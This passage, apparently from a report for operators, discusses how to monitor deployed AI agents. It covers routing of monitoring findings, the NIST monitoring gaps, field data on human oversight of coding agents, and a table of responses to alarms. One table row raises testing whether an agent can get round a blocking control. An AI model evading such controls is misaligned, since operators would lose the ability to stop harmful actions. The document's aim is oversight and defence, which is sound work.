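The experiment didn't test whether the shorter list contained the findings that mattered, because nobody compared the routing with expert judgements. Some of the 23 could be noise, since a threshold of two standard deviations flags about 2.3% of normally distributed values by chance, or about five of 220 runs.

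The routing also mishandled the most important fault. The invoice template caused 10,057 marginal findings, and the software sent them all to automated tracking without human review. But the system couldn't do its job while it misread most of its documents, and the method defines a failure that misses significant findings as critical.

Including exposure, which the experiment left out, would probably have corrected this. A single misread document may be marginal, but a fault that affects every run deserves a much higher rating. An operator could group identical findings, rate the group as a whole and send a person one alert instead of 10,057.

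### The gaps that NIST found

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published in March as AI 800-4, reports that other operators face similar problems. It divides monitoring into six categories, and neither AMDM nor the method that Boston and colleagues propose covers all of them.

| NIST category | What it covers | Shukla | Boston and colleagues |
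|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Yes | Yes |
| Operations | Whether the service and its infrastructure are consistent | Cost and tool use | Time and computing cost |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | User feedback | Review burden, but not tested |
| Security | Attacks and misuse | Not tested | Not tested |
| Compliance | Laws, standards and other rules | Partly, under safety | Partly, under suitability |
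| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | No | No |

NIST drew on expert opinion from three workshops, held in April and May 2025 with 33, 26 and 157 attendees, and on a review of 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the workshop comments into themes. This is a good way to learn what practitioners struggle with, but it can't show how common each problem is or which solutions work. The literature search ended in June 2025, before the Replit incident and most of the research on agents described here.

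Several of the gaps concern baselines. Workshop attendees questioned whether organisations had set performance baselines, and wanted thresholds for how far a system could deviate before somebody acted. They also found it hard to detect drift and to know when to re-evaluate. Rao and colleagues found that human factors were more prominent in the workshops than in the literature, and they think this may mean researchers have neglected the subject.

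The lack of reliable correct answers is a particular problem in deployment. Shukla had two people label the logs, and Boston and colleagues planted the errors themselves. An operator can have people grade a random sample of runs, but violations accumulate slowly. A weekly sample of 50 runs from the agent with a 2% violation rate would contain about one violation. After three months, the operator would have about 13 violations, enough for a rough check on the model judge but too few to detect a moderate rise in the violation rate.

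Attendees also said it was often unclear what an organisation planned to do after finding an anomaly. Shukla's algorithm ends with "mitigation or human review", and Boston and colleagues' severity levels determine who looks at a problem more than how to fix it.

### How people supervise agents in practice

Changes in human supervision can alter an agent's risk even if the agent stays the same. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has some of the best field data on this, from its coding agent, Claude Code, and from agents that customers built on its models. The data are from late 2025 and early 2026 and predate the current models.

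Experienced users of Claude Code gave it more freedom but also interrupted it more often. People with about 750 sessions let it act without approving each step in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for people with fewer than 50 sessions. Experienced users interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic suggests that experienced users had moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. Part of the difference may also arise because people who distrust the agent are less likely to stay for 750 sessions.

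Intervention rates are therefore an ambiguous sign of drift. An operator whose users became more experienced might see interruptions rise from 5% to 9% and conclude that an unchanged agent had got worse. An operator could also mistake inattention for improvement. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate suggests an improvement, but without that figure, the fall in interventions could equally have meant that people had stopped paying attention. Banks can use planted errors to tell whether interventions fell because the agent improved or because people became less attentive.

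Averages can also hide changes in the runs that matter most. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed, but the cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from about 25 minutes to more than 45 between October and January. A baseline should include these long turns because a long unsupervised run gives an agent more opportunity to do damage.

The agent also stopped on its own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not have stopped at the right moments. If an agent that handles payments starts asking questions less often, that could be an early warning, but the operator would have to check whether it asks the remaining questions at the right moments.

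Anthropic examined nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. In the sample, 0.8% of the actions, or about 8,000, seemed irreversible. At this rate, an agent that made 50 calls per run would take an average of two irreversible actions every five runs, though these would fall in fewer runs if such actions cluster.

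These figures are rough. Claude classified the calls and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true level of oversight is probably lower. Some of the riskiest actions may have been tests. Anthropic also can't reliably link a customer's calls into complete runs, so only the operator can compare live runs with the baseline.

Anthropic concludes that regulators should focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively, rather than require people to approve every action. That makes sense for coding, where people can test the work before they use it. It is less convincing for payments or messages to customers, because a person who intervenes afterwards can't reverse them.

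### Responses to an alarm

Before release, when nobody is under pressure to keep the agent running, an operator should decide how to respond to alarms. Many alarms need more than one of the four main responses, which are retesting the agent, narrowing its permissions, rolling back to an earlier version and filing an incident report.

| Finding | First response | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Violations cross the fixed limit, with no severe harm | Read the flagged runs and retest | Narrow permissions if the retest confirms the rise |
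| One severe violation, such as a refund to the wrong person | Suspend the permission involved and file an incident report | Retest after a fix, before restoring the permission |
| A control blocks a severe violation | File an internal incident report | Test whether the agent can get round the control |
| Violations rise just after an update | Roll back | Retest the new version separately |
| Refunds rise while identity checks fall | Require approval for payments | Read that day's runs |
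| A new kind of request appears | Send those requests to staff | Add them to the tests and retest |
| The same fault appears in every run | Check the monitor, then the connections between parts | Repair the fault and measure a new baseline |

Rerunning the release tests helps locate the cause of an alarm. If live violations have risen and the test score has fallen, the agent has probably changed, perhaps because the provider updated the model. If the test score is the same, the requests may have changed, or the model judge may have become less accurate.

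*RADE* (2026) proposes comparing two versions of a system by the share of requests whose type of outcome changes, for example from paying a refund to passing the case to staff. Suppose that, out of 200 requests, a new version of the refund agent passes six to staff that the old version paid, and pays six that the old version passed to staff. The number passed to staff is the same, but the share of changed outcomes is 12 / 200, or 6%. Those 12 requests are the ones to inspect, especially the six that the agent now pays.

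An unchanged agent can also score above zero, because its outcomes vary between runs, so the operator should first compare the old version with itself. With the refund agent's success rate of 90% and within-task correlation of 0.5, one run would succeed and the other fail in 9% of pairs of runs on the same task (2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5). The statistic also misses changes within one type of outcome, such as a refund of the wrong amount. *RADE* therefore recommends also scoring correctness and testing on new requests as well as the fixed set.

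**Narrowing the agent's permissions** is the best first response when the possible harm is severe and the cause is unknown. It takes effect immediately, and the operator can reverse it if the alarm was false. For the refund agent, the operator could lower the $60 limit or require approval for every payment. Approval helps only if staff have time to read the cases, so a lower limit may be safer on a busy day.

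Rolling back to the previous version works when the operator caused the problem by changing the model, instructions or tools. It won't help if fraudsters have found a new trick that also works on the old version. The provider may also have withdrawn the old model, so the operator should check in advance that a rollback is possible.

The operator should write an incident report whenever the agent has harmed someone or a control only just prevented harm. The report should include the trajectory, the versions and permissions in use, and the people affected. It is less clear who should receive it. Attendees at the NIST workshops didn't know where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw, and Rao and colleagues note that public incident databases each use their own criteria. An operator can at least list in advance the customers, suppliers and regulators it would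 have to notify.

Someone also needs the authority to act on an alarm at any hour, since an agent can do a lot of damage overnight. After investigating an alarm, the operator may decide to accept a higher violation rate, perhaps because the agent now handles harder cases. It should record the new baseline next to the original, with the reason for the change, so that a series of small increases stays visible.
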